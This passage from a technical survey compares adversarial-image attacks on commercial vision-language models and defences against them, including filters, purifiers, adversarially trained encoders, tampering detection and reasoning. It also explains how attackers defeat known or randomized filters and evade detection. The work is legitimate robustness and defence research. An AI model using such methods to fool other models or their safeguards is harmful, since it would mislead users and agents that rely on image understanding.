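| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (August) | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (August) | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
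| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The paper's own attack, IAU-FOA, averaged 75.0% on the first six models and 66.7% on the five from August. More than half of that drop comes from the choice of models rather than from greater robustness. The first group has two models from each provider, while three of the five August models are versions of GPT-5.6, and GPT is the hardest family to attack. Weighting each provider equally raises the August average to 71.9%.

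The table also allows an unusually direct comparison between model versions, because the images, the bound and the scoring rule stayed the same. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rates of M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack fell by 13 to 14 points and IAU-FOA's fell by 8. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the rates for all three attacks fell by 4 to 7 points. From Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash, however, all three rose by 3 or 4 points, so newer models are not always harder to fool.

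Shahgir and colleagues tested PRAFAttack on three more recent models. They used five surrogates, 300 steps and a bound of 16 levels, and turned reasoning off or kept it low. They used the open model Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, again with a threshold of 0.5. The last column shows the average for the same attack on six open models.

| Images (1,000 pairs each) | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Commercial average | Open average |
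|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.9% | 69.1% | 45.5% | 48.8% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet, other classes | 30.4% | 64.7% | 41.6% | 45.6% | 69.5% |
| ObjectNet | 16.4% | 45.9% | 28.3% | 30.2% | 53.6% |

The average attack success rate is about 24 points lower on commercial models than on open ones for every set of images, but the commercial models vary widely. PRAFAttack succeeded more often on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Phi-4-reasoning-vision, the most resistant of the open models, and almost as often as on Kimi-VL. Keeping a model's weights secret forces an attacker to use surrogates, but doesn't by itself make the model hard to fool with them.

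Switching from ImageNet to ObjectNet pictures cut the attack's success rate on all three models, by about a third on Claude and Gemini and by half on GPT. Rates measured on tidy photographs with one clear subject may therefore be much higher than those for ordinary snapshots.

Starting PRAFAttack from a perturbation made by SPARK, the learned generator, raised the attack's success rate on ImageNet pairs from 48.8% to 53.2%. Over all 3,000 pairs, the gain was 4.3 points on GPT-6.1 Sol, 4.0 on Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1 on Gemini 4 Argon. These gains are small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals all lie above 2 points.

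### Comparing the two sets of results

PRAFAttack's 48.8% and IAU-FOA's 66.7% are hard to compare because different people measured them on different models, with different judges and images. On open models, the two attacks look about equally strong in their developers' own tests, but PRAFAttack did 15 points worse on the open models that Shahgir and colleagues tested. If their set-up also lowered its commercial rate by 15 points, that would account for most of the gap.

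The choice of judge probably explains a large part of this. When Shahgir and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Terra rescore the captions from their open models, low success rates rose the most. On ObjectNet images, for example, PRAFAttack's rate on Phi-4-reasoning-vision rose from 34.1% to 48.8%. A similar shift would raise GPT-6.1 Sol's 31.9% into the 40s, with no change to the images or the model's replies.

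A stricter judge can explain only part of the difference, because it should lower every provider's rate. PRAFAttack's rate on Claude Opus 5.5 is only about 6 points below IAU-FOA's rate on Claude Opus 5. The gap is 27 points between GPT-6.1 Sol and the average of the three GPT-5.6 models, and 36 points between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Either the newer GPT and Gemini models are harder to attack, or IAU-FOA suits those two families better than PRAFAttack does. Running both attacks on the same models with the same judge would show which explanation is right.

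### Differences between providers

The four strongest attacks (M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack, IAU-FOA and PRAFAttack) all had their lowest success rates against GPT, out of the three model families. This was true with either GPT-4o or Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, so it is unlikely to result from how one judge scores captions. The differences are far too large to be sampling error, which is about 1.5 points for a rate measured on 1,000 pairs.

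Whether Claude or Gemini comes next depends on the attack. M-Attack-V2 does better on every Claude model than on any Gemini model, but MPCAttack does not. The two attacks score within 1.4 points of each other on each of the eight GPT and Claude models, but MPCAttack leads by 15 to 17 points on the three Gemini models. Its higher average in the comparison by Jia and colleagues therefore comes almost entirely from Gemini.

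MPCAttack may do better on Gemini because one of its surrogate encoders happens to resemble Gemini's. On open models, M-Attack-V2 nearly matched MPCAttack once InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 were added to its surrogates, which fits this explanation. Testing M-Attack-V2 on Gemini with the same encoders would show whether the gap closes there too.

IAU-FOA's advantage was largest on the GPT models, where it beat the better of the other two attacks by 24 to 31 points, compared with 7 to 12 on Claude and Gemini. Its random changes of brightness and colour may be part of the reason. When Jia and colleagues removed them in a test with 100 pairs, the success rate fell by 31 points on GPT-5.4, 26 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20 on GPT-5.5, but by only 8 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. OpenAI may prepare images in a way that disrupts perturbations tuned to one level of brightness, but a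 difference in the encoder could equally explain the result.

These patterns make it hard to rank providers on a single scale of robustness. A model may resist one attack only because its encoder differs from that attack's surrogates. The GPT-5.6 models looked fairly safe against MPCAttack, which succeeded 25% to 32% of the time, but IAU-FOA roughly doubled those rates at the same perturbation bound.

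Attack success rates tend to be similar for models from the same provider. Under IAU-FOA, the three GPT-5.6 models are within 6 points of each other, and the two older Gemini models are within 1.3. That would make sense if models from the same provider shared a vision encoder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 are further apart, at 8 points, and the more capable model is easier to fool. Success rates alone are weak evidence of shared components, because two quite different encoders can fail equally often. Checking whether two models fail on the same images would be more informative, and researchers could do this with the replies they have already collected.

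The reversal between GPT and Claude is the largest change, and outsiders cannot determine its cause. The companies may have replaced their vision encoders, changed how they resize images, or trained on adversarial examples. Li and colleagues released M-Attack's code and some of its images in 2025, so a developer could have trained against that attack specifically. None of this explains why Claude became easier to attack, unless a new encoder happened to be more similar to the public ones. Anthropic could test that by comparing its old and new encoders with CLIP on the same adversarial images.

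### Results on 100 pairs and on 1,000

Jia and colleagues found that IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on 100 pairs but 75.0% on 1,000 against the same six commercial models. The two rival attacks show nearly the same gap, so tuning on the smaller set probably doesn't explain it.

| Attack | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 63.8% | 53.7% | 10.1 points |
| MPCAttack | 69.0% | 58.9% | 10.1 points |
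| IAU-FOA | 85.5% | 75.0% | 10.5 points |

If tuning were the main cause, IAU-FOA should have gained clearly more than the other attacks on the 100 pairs. The simplest explanation is that those pairs are easier for every attack. If so, the comparison between attacks is sound on either set, but the 85.5% figure overstates how often IAU-FOA works.

An easy sample of this kind would be fairly unlikely. If the true rate is 75% and, in the worst case, all six models succeed and fail on the same pairs, the standard error for 100 pairs is 4.3 points. Fewer than 2% of random samples would then miss the true rate by 10.5 points or more. Alternatively, the commercial models or the judge may have changed between the two sets of tests, which would also have affected all three attacks.

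M-Attack's rates also fell when Li and colleagues tested 1,000 images instead of 100 at the same threshold: from 95% to 86.8% on GPT-4o, from 78% to 76.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 29% to 19.4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both groups took their source photographs from the dataset of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. If researchers keep reusing the same 100 photographs from it, one easy sample could inflate the figures in several papers. In that case, the rival attacks' rates may also be partly due to tuning on those photographs.

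Whatever the cause, rates based on 100 pairs should be discounted somewhat. These include the rates Zhao, Li and colleagues report for M-Attack-V2, which are 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The M-Attack-V2 rates are also based on the looser threshold of 0.3, so they are not comparable with those in the eleven-model table.

### Who ran the tests

Nearly all of these figures come from researchers presenting their own attack, who have good reason to tune it carefully and less reason to tune the attacks they compare it with. They also often choose settings by testing them on the target commercial models. Li and colleagues used a smaller step size for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for the other models, which gave 29% instead of about 26%. An attacker who could not query Claude beforehand would not have known to do this.

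IAU-FOA's settings came from tests on the six models in the main comparison, so the August models, which played no part in that choice, are a fairer test. On these newer models, IAU-FOA's average lead over MPCAttack grew from about 26 points to 30 on GPT, but fell from about 11 to 10 on Gemini and from 11 to 7 on Claude. Tuning to the original six models may explain some of the lead on Claude, but probably not most of the attack's strength.

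Shahgir and colleagues' test of PRAFAttack is the closest of these to an independent replication. None of them worked on PRAFAttack, and they wanted to show that SPARK could improve even the best attack. This gave them a reason to make PRAFAttack a strong baseline, but also some reason to leave room for improvement. Their results confirm that PRAFAttack transfers to commercial models, though at much lower rates than its developers found on open ones.

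Reported success rates for older attacks can differ widely between papers. Li and colleagues measured AdvDiffVLM's success rate at 2% or less on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jia and colleagues measured it at 11.6% on GPT-5.5 and 32.4% on Claude Opus 4.8, even though they used a stricter threshold. M-Attack's success rate also rose on Claude models, but its results on GPT models do not match AdvDiffVLM's increase there. A difference in how the two groups ran AdvDiffVLM seems as likely to explain the GPT increase as a change in the models.

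### What a short caption can show

All the 2026 tests with known prompts call for a brief description. Jia and colleagues allow 25 words and Shahgir and colleagues allow 20. The limit makes scoring easier but forces the model to choose one main subject. If an image looks to the model partly like a dog and partly like a car, a longer answer might mention both or describe the picture as odd, but a short caption that mentions only the car counts as a complete success.

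Users also ask specific questions, such as how many people are in a photograph. That question directs the model toward the people in the image, so an attack that changes the caption may not change the answer. White-box perturbations made for one question often failed on others, so these rates may not carry over from captions to other tasks.

Jia et al. and Li et al. both used photographs resized to 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than a phone photograph. Their results don't show what happens when a service shrinks a large uploaded picture before the model processes it.

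The gap is widest for agents, systems that read a screenshot and then click or type. Shahgir and colleagues cite such agents as a reason for their work, but they test the model by showing it one picture by itself and asking for a caption. In a screenshot, the altered picture fills only part of the image, at a size the attacker may not control, and the surrounding text gives the model other information. The attack also matters only if the misreading changes what the agent does. A caption success rate doesn't account for these conditions, and it could be much higher or somewhat lower than the rate at which an agent takes a wrong action.

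### Testing a model that can change

A company can change a commercial model, its image resizing or its filters without announcing it or renaming the model, and can withdraw the model altogether. A researcher who gets a different result a year later may therefore be unable to tell whether the original measurement was wrong. Saving the adversarial images and the model's replies at least lets others score them again. Recording the test date also helps, as Jia and colleagues did for their August tests.

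The model that judges the results can change in the same way. Jia and colleagues use GPT-4o, so others can repeat their measurement only if OpenAI keeps that model available and unchanged. Shahgir and colleagues avoid this problem by using an open judge, which anyone can store and run again.

Replies also vary from one query to the next, even when the service stays the same. On open models this hardly affected the average, and this is probably also true of commercial models over 1,000 pairs. But a single example is much weaker evidence, since the model might describe the same image correctly on the next try. Sending each image several times would show how many successes are stable.

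Captioning the clean target image twice with each commercial model would also help, as it would for Phi-4-reasoning-vision. If GPT's two captions agreed less often than Claude's, part of the difference between the providers would come from how consistently they describe images. The test needs no adversarial images, and any of these research groups could run it in an afternoon.

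## Image processing, purification and adversarially trained encoders as defences

An adversarial image passes through several ordinary processing steps before it reaches a model's vision encoder, and each can remove part of the perturbation. Operators can add stronger filters or retrain the encoder to be less sensitive to small pixel changes. They might also hope that a capable model will notice the tampering or reason correctly despite it.

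### From the file to the encoder

Saving the image weakens the attack least. Rounding to whole levels moves each value by up to half a level, which hardly matters for a perturbation of 8 or 16 levels. Rounding has no effect on an attack that starts from the clean image and always takes steps of exactly one level.

JPEG compression removes more. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and writes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by that pattern's own fixed number and rounds the result. This number is generally larger for finer patterns, because people see fine detail less well.

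With JPEG's standard brightness table at quality 75, raising every pixel in a flat grey block by 3 levels adds 24 to the coefficient for the uniform pattern. JPEG divides this by 8 and stores a 3, so the change survives intact. A checkerboard that alternates between +3 and −3 levels changes every pixel by the same amount, but it gives the finest pattern a coefficient of about 20. JPEG divides this by 50 and rounds the result to zero, so the checkerboard disappears.

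Shrinking an image also weakens fine perturbations more than coarse ones. Halving the width and height averages the pixels in groups of four. If the signs of the perturbation vary independently from pixel to pixel, this halves its typical size, but a change with the same sign across a wider area keeps its full strength. Most published tests use images 224 pixels wide, which many current models enlarge. Enlarging keeps most of the detail but shifts it relative to the encoder's grid of patches.

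Many models also cut large images into tiles and encode each one separately, often along with a small copy of the whole image. Each tile contains only part of the perturbation, at a scale the attacker may not have expected. Optimising the perturbation over random crops partly counters this. LLaVA-1.6 uses tiles, and Jia and colleagues still fooled it with most of their images.

Sign steps produce plenty of fine detail, since neighbouring values can move in opposite directions, but an attacker can avoid much of it. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, split the gradient into wave patterns before each sign step and multiply each pattern by

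(1 − d)^p

where d runs from 0 for the coarsest pattern to 1 for the finest, and p = 1.5 worked best. They wanted better transfer, on the theory that the finest parts of the gradient are peculiar to the surrogate. Without this weighting, their attack's success fell from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 72.7% on Claude Opus 4.6, but rose from 50.8% to 53.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. Attackers can evidently give up a good deal of fine detail at little cost.

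### Six filters against three attacks

Jia and colleagues put adversarial images through six filters and then tested them on six commercial models. The table gives the average success rate over the six models, with 100 image pairs and a perturbation bound of 16 levels.

| Filter | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
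| 4-bit colour | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

Total-variation minimisation smooths the image but is designed to preserve strong edges. ComDefend and DISCO are neural networks trained to reconstruct clean images. "None" means the researchers added no filter, though each service still processed the image in its own way.

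Reducing images to 4-bit colour has a weak effect because it erases some changes and roughly doubles others, so much of the overall pattern survives. The filter leaves 16 possible values per channel, spaced 17 levels apart. Values from 120 to 127 all become 119, so adding 7 to a pixel value of 120 makes no difference to the output. Adding 8 gives 128, which becomes 136, so the output changes by 17.

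The median filter replaces each value with the median of the nine values in the 3 by 3 square around it, which removes isolated spikes. It did about as well as the two learned filters, and with 100 pairs the differences between the three are too small to rank them.

None of the filters stopped IAU-FOA, the strongest attack. Under DISCO, the best of the filters, IAU-FOA kept 69% of its successes, compared with 55% for MPCAttack and 47% for M-Attack-V2. Its success rate under DISCO was only about five percentage points below that of M-Attack-V2 with no added filter, so an attacker can undo most of DISCO's benefit by switching to a better attack.

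DiffPure, a more drastic filter, adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested it on GPT-5 against FOA, the predecessor of IAU-FOA. DiffPure reduced FOA's success rate from 75.8% to 19.7%, whereas Gaussian smoothing left it at 58.7% and JPEG compression at 61.9%. These rates count similarity scores of 0.3 or more as successes, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

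Yao and colleagues also tested their own attack, PSI, which builds the perturbation inside a diffusion model and sets no fixed ℓ∞ bound on the finished image. DiffPure reduced PSI's success rate from 78.6% to 34.2%. Purifiers like DiffPure are less effective at removing changes that already look like natural image content.

### The cost on clean images

The attack success rates above count only how often the model described the attacker's target. A defence can lower them without making the model describe the picture correctly. For example, a filter that painted every image grey would defeat every targeted attack. A full test would also measure the accuracy of the model's answers on filtered images, both clean and attacked.

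The likely damage to the image differs between filters. JPEG compression at quality 75 should do little harm, because most photographs on the web have already been compressed in a similar way. Reducing the number of colours puts visible bands in a clear sky. The 3×3 median filter deletes any straight line one pixel wide, because the line fills only three of the nine pixels in the square, so the median is a background value. Small lettering often has strokes about that thin in an image 224 pixels wide.

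Learned purifiers carry a different risk because they may add plausible detail that was not in the original image. That might be harmless in a holiday photograph but would be a serious fault in a receipt or a medical scan.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, applied strong random transformations to images just before an ordinary LLaVA-type model processed them. They report that this raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of specially trained models, with minimal loss on clean images. The attacker in this test knew the model's weights but not the transformations.

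### When the attacker knows the filter

That last condition matters a great deal, because a filter that the attacker knows is just another layer to differentiate through. Suppose the filter F is linear, such as a blur, and write g for the gradient of the attacker's score with respect to the filtered image. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original pixels is Fᵀg. If the unfiltered model has the same gradient g, the gains from one sign step are

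filter unknown: ε Σᵢ (Fᵀg)ᵢ · sign(gᵢ)  and  filter known: ε‖Fᵀg‖₁

By this measure, an attacker who knows about the filter can never do worse than one who doesn't, and will often do better. For example, two neighbouring pixels might have g = (1, −0.8), and the filter might replace both with their average. Without the filter, the sign step raises the first pixel, lowers the second and gains 1.8ε. With the filter, these changes cancel and the step gains nothing. An attacker who knows about the filter raises both pixels instead and gains 0.2ε. The filter still reduces the gain, but testing it only against an attacker who doesn't know about it would make the protection look perfect.

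Rounding filters, such as JPEG and 4-bit colour, have no useful gradient because their output stays constant under tiny changes and then jumps. Plain PGD will therefore fail against them, as it did against classifiers with very large logits, which also gave it no useful gradient. But the attacker can run the real filter when computing the loss and treat the filter as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient.

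A randomized filter is harder to get around, but the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws of the filter, much as M-Attack-V2 averages over crops. The resulting perturbation works under most of the transformations, although it may be weaker.

Jia and colleagues and Yao and colleagues tested filters against general-purpose attacks, not attacks designed to defeat each filter, so defenders should treat their results as close to the best case. A commercial service can gain some protection by keeping its filter secret, but there are few common filters, and an attacker could optimise against all of them at once.

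### Retraining the encoder

Adversarial training, the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues, doesn't rely on secrecy. For vision-language models, the vision encoder is the natural network to train.

Mao, Geng and colleagues proposed TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, in 2022. Write φ(x) for CLIP's global feature for an image x, and tₖ for its text vector for "A photo of" followed by the name of class k. For an image of class y, TeCoA's loss is

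L_TeCoA = −log( exp cos(φ(x + δ), t_y) / Σₖ exp cos(φ(x + δ), tₖ) )

PGD adjusts δ to raise this loss, and training updates the encoder to lower it. The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that standard adversarial training broke the match between CLIP's images and texts, and that TeCoA is designed to preserve it by keeping the text vectors in the loss.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with using a TeCoA encoder in a vision-language model. TeCoA trains only on the class names of ImageNet, so features for anything else can drift. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so training can stretch or shrink the feature vectors arbitrarily without changing the loss. A connector trained on the original vectors may not work with the new ones.

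Their own method, FARE, uses no text at all. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and minimises

L_FARE = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x)‖²,  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximization is the same kind of untargeted, encoder-only attack that works so well on LLaVA. Because it includes δ = 0, a low loss means that the new encoder's outputs are close to the original's on clean images. FARE's encoder can therefore replace the original in an existing model without retraining the connector or the language model.

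Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the new features can still be matched with text. If the old and new features of an image differ by a distance r, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2r divided by the length of the longer feature vector. With features of length 10 and a difference of 1, the similarity can change by at most 0.2. The proof concerns the global feature, but LLaVA reads the patch features, so experiments are needed to show that the new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA.

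Training took two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image and used about 0.2% of the computation of the original CLIP training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses the same settings for TeCoA because they give better results than TeCoA's original settings, which were only two PGD steps and a bound of 1 level.

### Gains and losses in LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues swapped the retrained encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked the whole model with a series of Auto-PGD runs. The number after each method is its training bound in levels. Each pair of columns gives the scores on clean images and under attack at 4 levels.

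| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | Attacked | VQAv2, clean | Attacked | TextVQA, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| FARE, 2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| TeCoA, 4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE, 4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

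FARE keeps much more of the clean performance than TeCoA at the same training bound, and is usually at least as robust. With FARE trained at a bound of 4 levels, LLaVA still lost about 8% of its clean score on general questions, 11% on captions and 26% on TextVQA, which requires reading. An encoder trained to ignore small pixel changes may also ignore the thin strokes of letters.

Clean accuracy fell more on images unlike the training photographs. When Schlarmann and colleagues used CLIP on its own to classify satellite images, the 4-level FARE encoder reduced clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%. The average over 13 datasets fell from 73.1% to 61.1%.

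The robust scores are well above zero but far below the clean ones, so an attacker with the weights can still ruin most captions. Forcing the model to produce an exact sentence is harder. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of Auto-PGD on 25 images for each of six target sentences, including one advising the user to sell stocks. At 4 levels, LLaVA produced the target every time with the original encoder, but never in 150 attempts with either encoder trained at 4 levels.

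### Retrained encoders and transfer

Perturbations made on the original CLIP encoder also stopped working. Images that Schlarmann and colleagues had optimised against OpenFlamingo at 4 levels reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 with the original encoder, but the score was 108.8 with the 4-level FARE encoder. This was a fairly easy test, because the attack was not specifically designed to transfer between models.

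Yao and colleagues ran a harder test, with the 4-level FARE encoder inside BLIP-2 and perturbations of up to 16 levels. Three older attacks succeeded on less than 1% of images, but M-Attack succeeded on 53.2%, FOA on 54.4% and PSI on 64.3%. These rates again use the lenient threshold of 0.3. Even so, an encoder trained against changes of 4 levels doesn't withstand a well-made perturbation four times as large, even when the attacker has no access to the encoder.

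Yao and colleagues suggest that PSI does better because its changes differ from the pixel-by-pixel changes used to train the encoder. Adversarial training generally protects best against the kind and size of change used in training, but an attacker can use other kinds or sizes.

### Larger-scale adversarial training

Several later methods keep the plug-in approach but change what the new encoder must preserve. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), PMG-AFT matches the original model's predictions, and AdvFLYP matches both its predictions and its features. The paper's own method sets how far the new encoder may drift on each image, based on how CLIP's text encoder responds near that image.

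Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to the original CLIP limits how robust an encoder's features can become. They built new LLaVA-type models around encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on web-scale image and text data. Under strong attacks, the new models scored on average 28 CIDEr points higher on captioning and 11.7% higher on question answering than models with plug-in encoders.

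One way to choose an encoder before a full training run is to learn a single matrix that maps its features to CLIP's, then attack a CLIP-style classifier that uses the mapped features. In this test, encoders trained adversarially on images and text kept much of their accuracy. Those trained adversarially only as ImageNet classifiers did much worse, so robustness in a classifier doesn't guarantee robustness in a vision-language model.

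Adversarial training of a complete vision-language model made performance worse on both clean and attacked images when the model started from an ordinary CLIP encoder. This training adjusts the connector and the language model, which probably cannot recover information that the encoder's features have already lost. When the model started from a robust encoder, the same training added a further 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% in question answering.

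Delta2-LLaVA, a 2025 model, combines web-scale adversarial training of the encoder with adversarial instruction tuning, both at 8 levels. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, list its scores under attack at 4 levels:

| Model | COCO captions | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE, 2 | 31.0 | 23.0% | 9.1% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 95.4 | 61.0% | 32.4% |

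Under attack, Delta2-LLaVA's scores are more than 80% of those ordinary LLaVA gets on clean images. On TextVQA, it scores higher under attack than LLaVA with the 4-level FARE encoder does on clean images. If these results hold up against attacks designed for the model, the loss of reading ability under FARE was due more to light retraining on one dataset than to any unavoidable conflict with robustness. The drawback is that PGD multiplies the computation needed for every training image, and the collection is enormous.

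Robust training also changes what a successful attack looks like. McDonald and colleagues used PGD to make models call a football a cube. A noise-like pattern that left the ball round was enough to fool ordinary LLaVA, but the attack on Delta2-LLaVA succeeded only by reshaping the ball into something like a cube. That kind of change is much easier for a person to notice.

### Whether models notice the tampering

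Models sometimes mention that an image looks odd. Yao and colleagues counted how often a successful attack also drew a warning, meaning any hint of tampering in the caption, such as the words "artifact", "overlay" or "perturbed". In a separate test, they told each model to look for signs of manipulation and counted a detection only if the model gave a probability above 0.8. The table shows the results for FOA at 16 levels.

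| Model | All successes | Successes without a warning | Detected when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 56.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.5% | 63.4% | 99% |
| Grok-4 | 80.0% | 72.7% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.6% | 10.4% | 0% |

GPT-5 gave an unprompted warning in about a quarter of the successful attacks, and Grok-4 in about a tenth. For PSI, GPT-5 did so in a fifth. These figures may overstate how well the models warn users, because "overlay" can describe an innocent double exposure, and a user told that a picture has a "noise pattern" may not realise that someone has tampered with it.

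Asking models directly gave much better results. GPT-5, Gemini and Grok-4 detected nearly all the FOA images and between 82% and 85% of the PSI images, and flagged no clean ones. This suggests that a service could ask its model to inspect each upload first, though false alarms could be a problem because adversarial images are presumably rare. If one upload in 10,000 is adversarial, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would produce about 100 false alarms for every real detection. Scans, screenshots and heavily compressed pictures would test that rate better than a standard set of clean photographs. Attackers could also adapt by making the perturbation smaller, or by optimising it to look clean to an open model given the same instructions.

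Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the hardest model to fool, but it was also very poor at detecting perturbed images. It detected at most 4% of the images from any attack except AnyAttack, for which it detected 97%. Yao and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a robust model does not register the perturbation, and so is not misled by it but cannot detect it either. This explanation rests on one model, and it fits the warnings poorly, since Claude gave a warning in more than a quarter of the successful FOA attacks on it. Later Claude models are much easier to fool, so running the same detection test on them would show whether they are also better at detecting perturbations.

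### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning for longer before answering might help a model detect that its initial interpretation is implausible. Yuan and colleagues tested this by attacking three commercial models with and without their reasoning modes, using 1,000 image pairs, a bound of 16 levels and a threshold of 0.5. FRA-Attack is their method. Each cell gives the attack success rate without reasoning, then with it.

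| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4%, 23.0% | 49.2%, 45.6% | 26.8%, 26.8% |
| FOA | 27.3%, 27.7% | 51.3%, 51.1% | 30.9%, 34.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9%, 38.8% | 64.5%, 66.7% | 47.5%, 45.4% |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5%, 46.1% | 76.8%, 74.0% | 50.8%, 51.0% |

With reasoning switched on, success rose in six of the twelve comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in one, and the average change was zero. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception of the image before reasoning begins, so the reasoning can draw only on corrupted evidence. The task may also matter, because a request for a caption gives a model little reason to recheck its interpretation of the image, while a question about an inconsistency in the image might prompt it to do so.

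Reasoning helps against some other attacks. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that giving OpenAI's o1 models more computation at answering time often drove attack success towards zero, with important exceptions that included images. McDonald and colleagues recount that the adversarial images Dong and colleagues had made for Bard fooled o1's vision version 46% of the time, and still 39% with the most computation shown.

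McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if the model can already partly interpret the attacked input, which depends on how closely the input's parts resemble the training data. They tested this with pictures containing a visible insult and a prompt telling the model not to let the insult influence its answer. They then used PGD, with a bound of 16 levels, to try to make the model repeat the insult. The measure was the loss on the attacker's chosen text, which is higher when the model is less likely to write that text.

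After 300 steps, the instruction to ignore the text raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 on Delta2-LLaVA but made almost no difference with the FARE encoder, where the losses were 7.0 and 7.2. On ordinary LLaVA, the attack fully succeeded despite the instruction. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the gap for Delta2-LLaVA is far larger than the variation between runs.

They then tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open model that reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning gave it little extra protection against the Bard images at first, but helped significantly after they retrained its vision encoder with FARE's method. For one picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model's reasoning noted the snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and concluded that it wasn't there, and the model's answer was wrong. The Bard images come from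 a 2023 attack that now rarely works on commercial models, so repeating the test with images from IAU-FOA or PRAFAttack would show whether combining a robust encoder with longer reasoning protects against current attacks.
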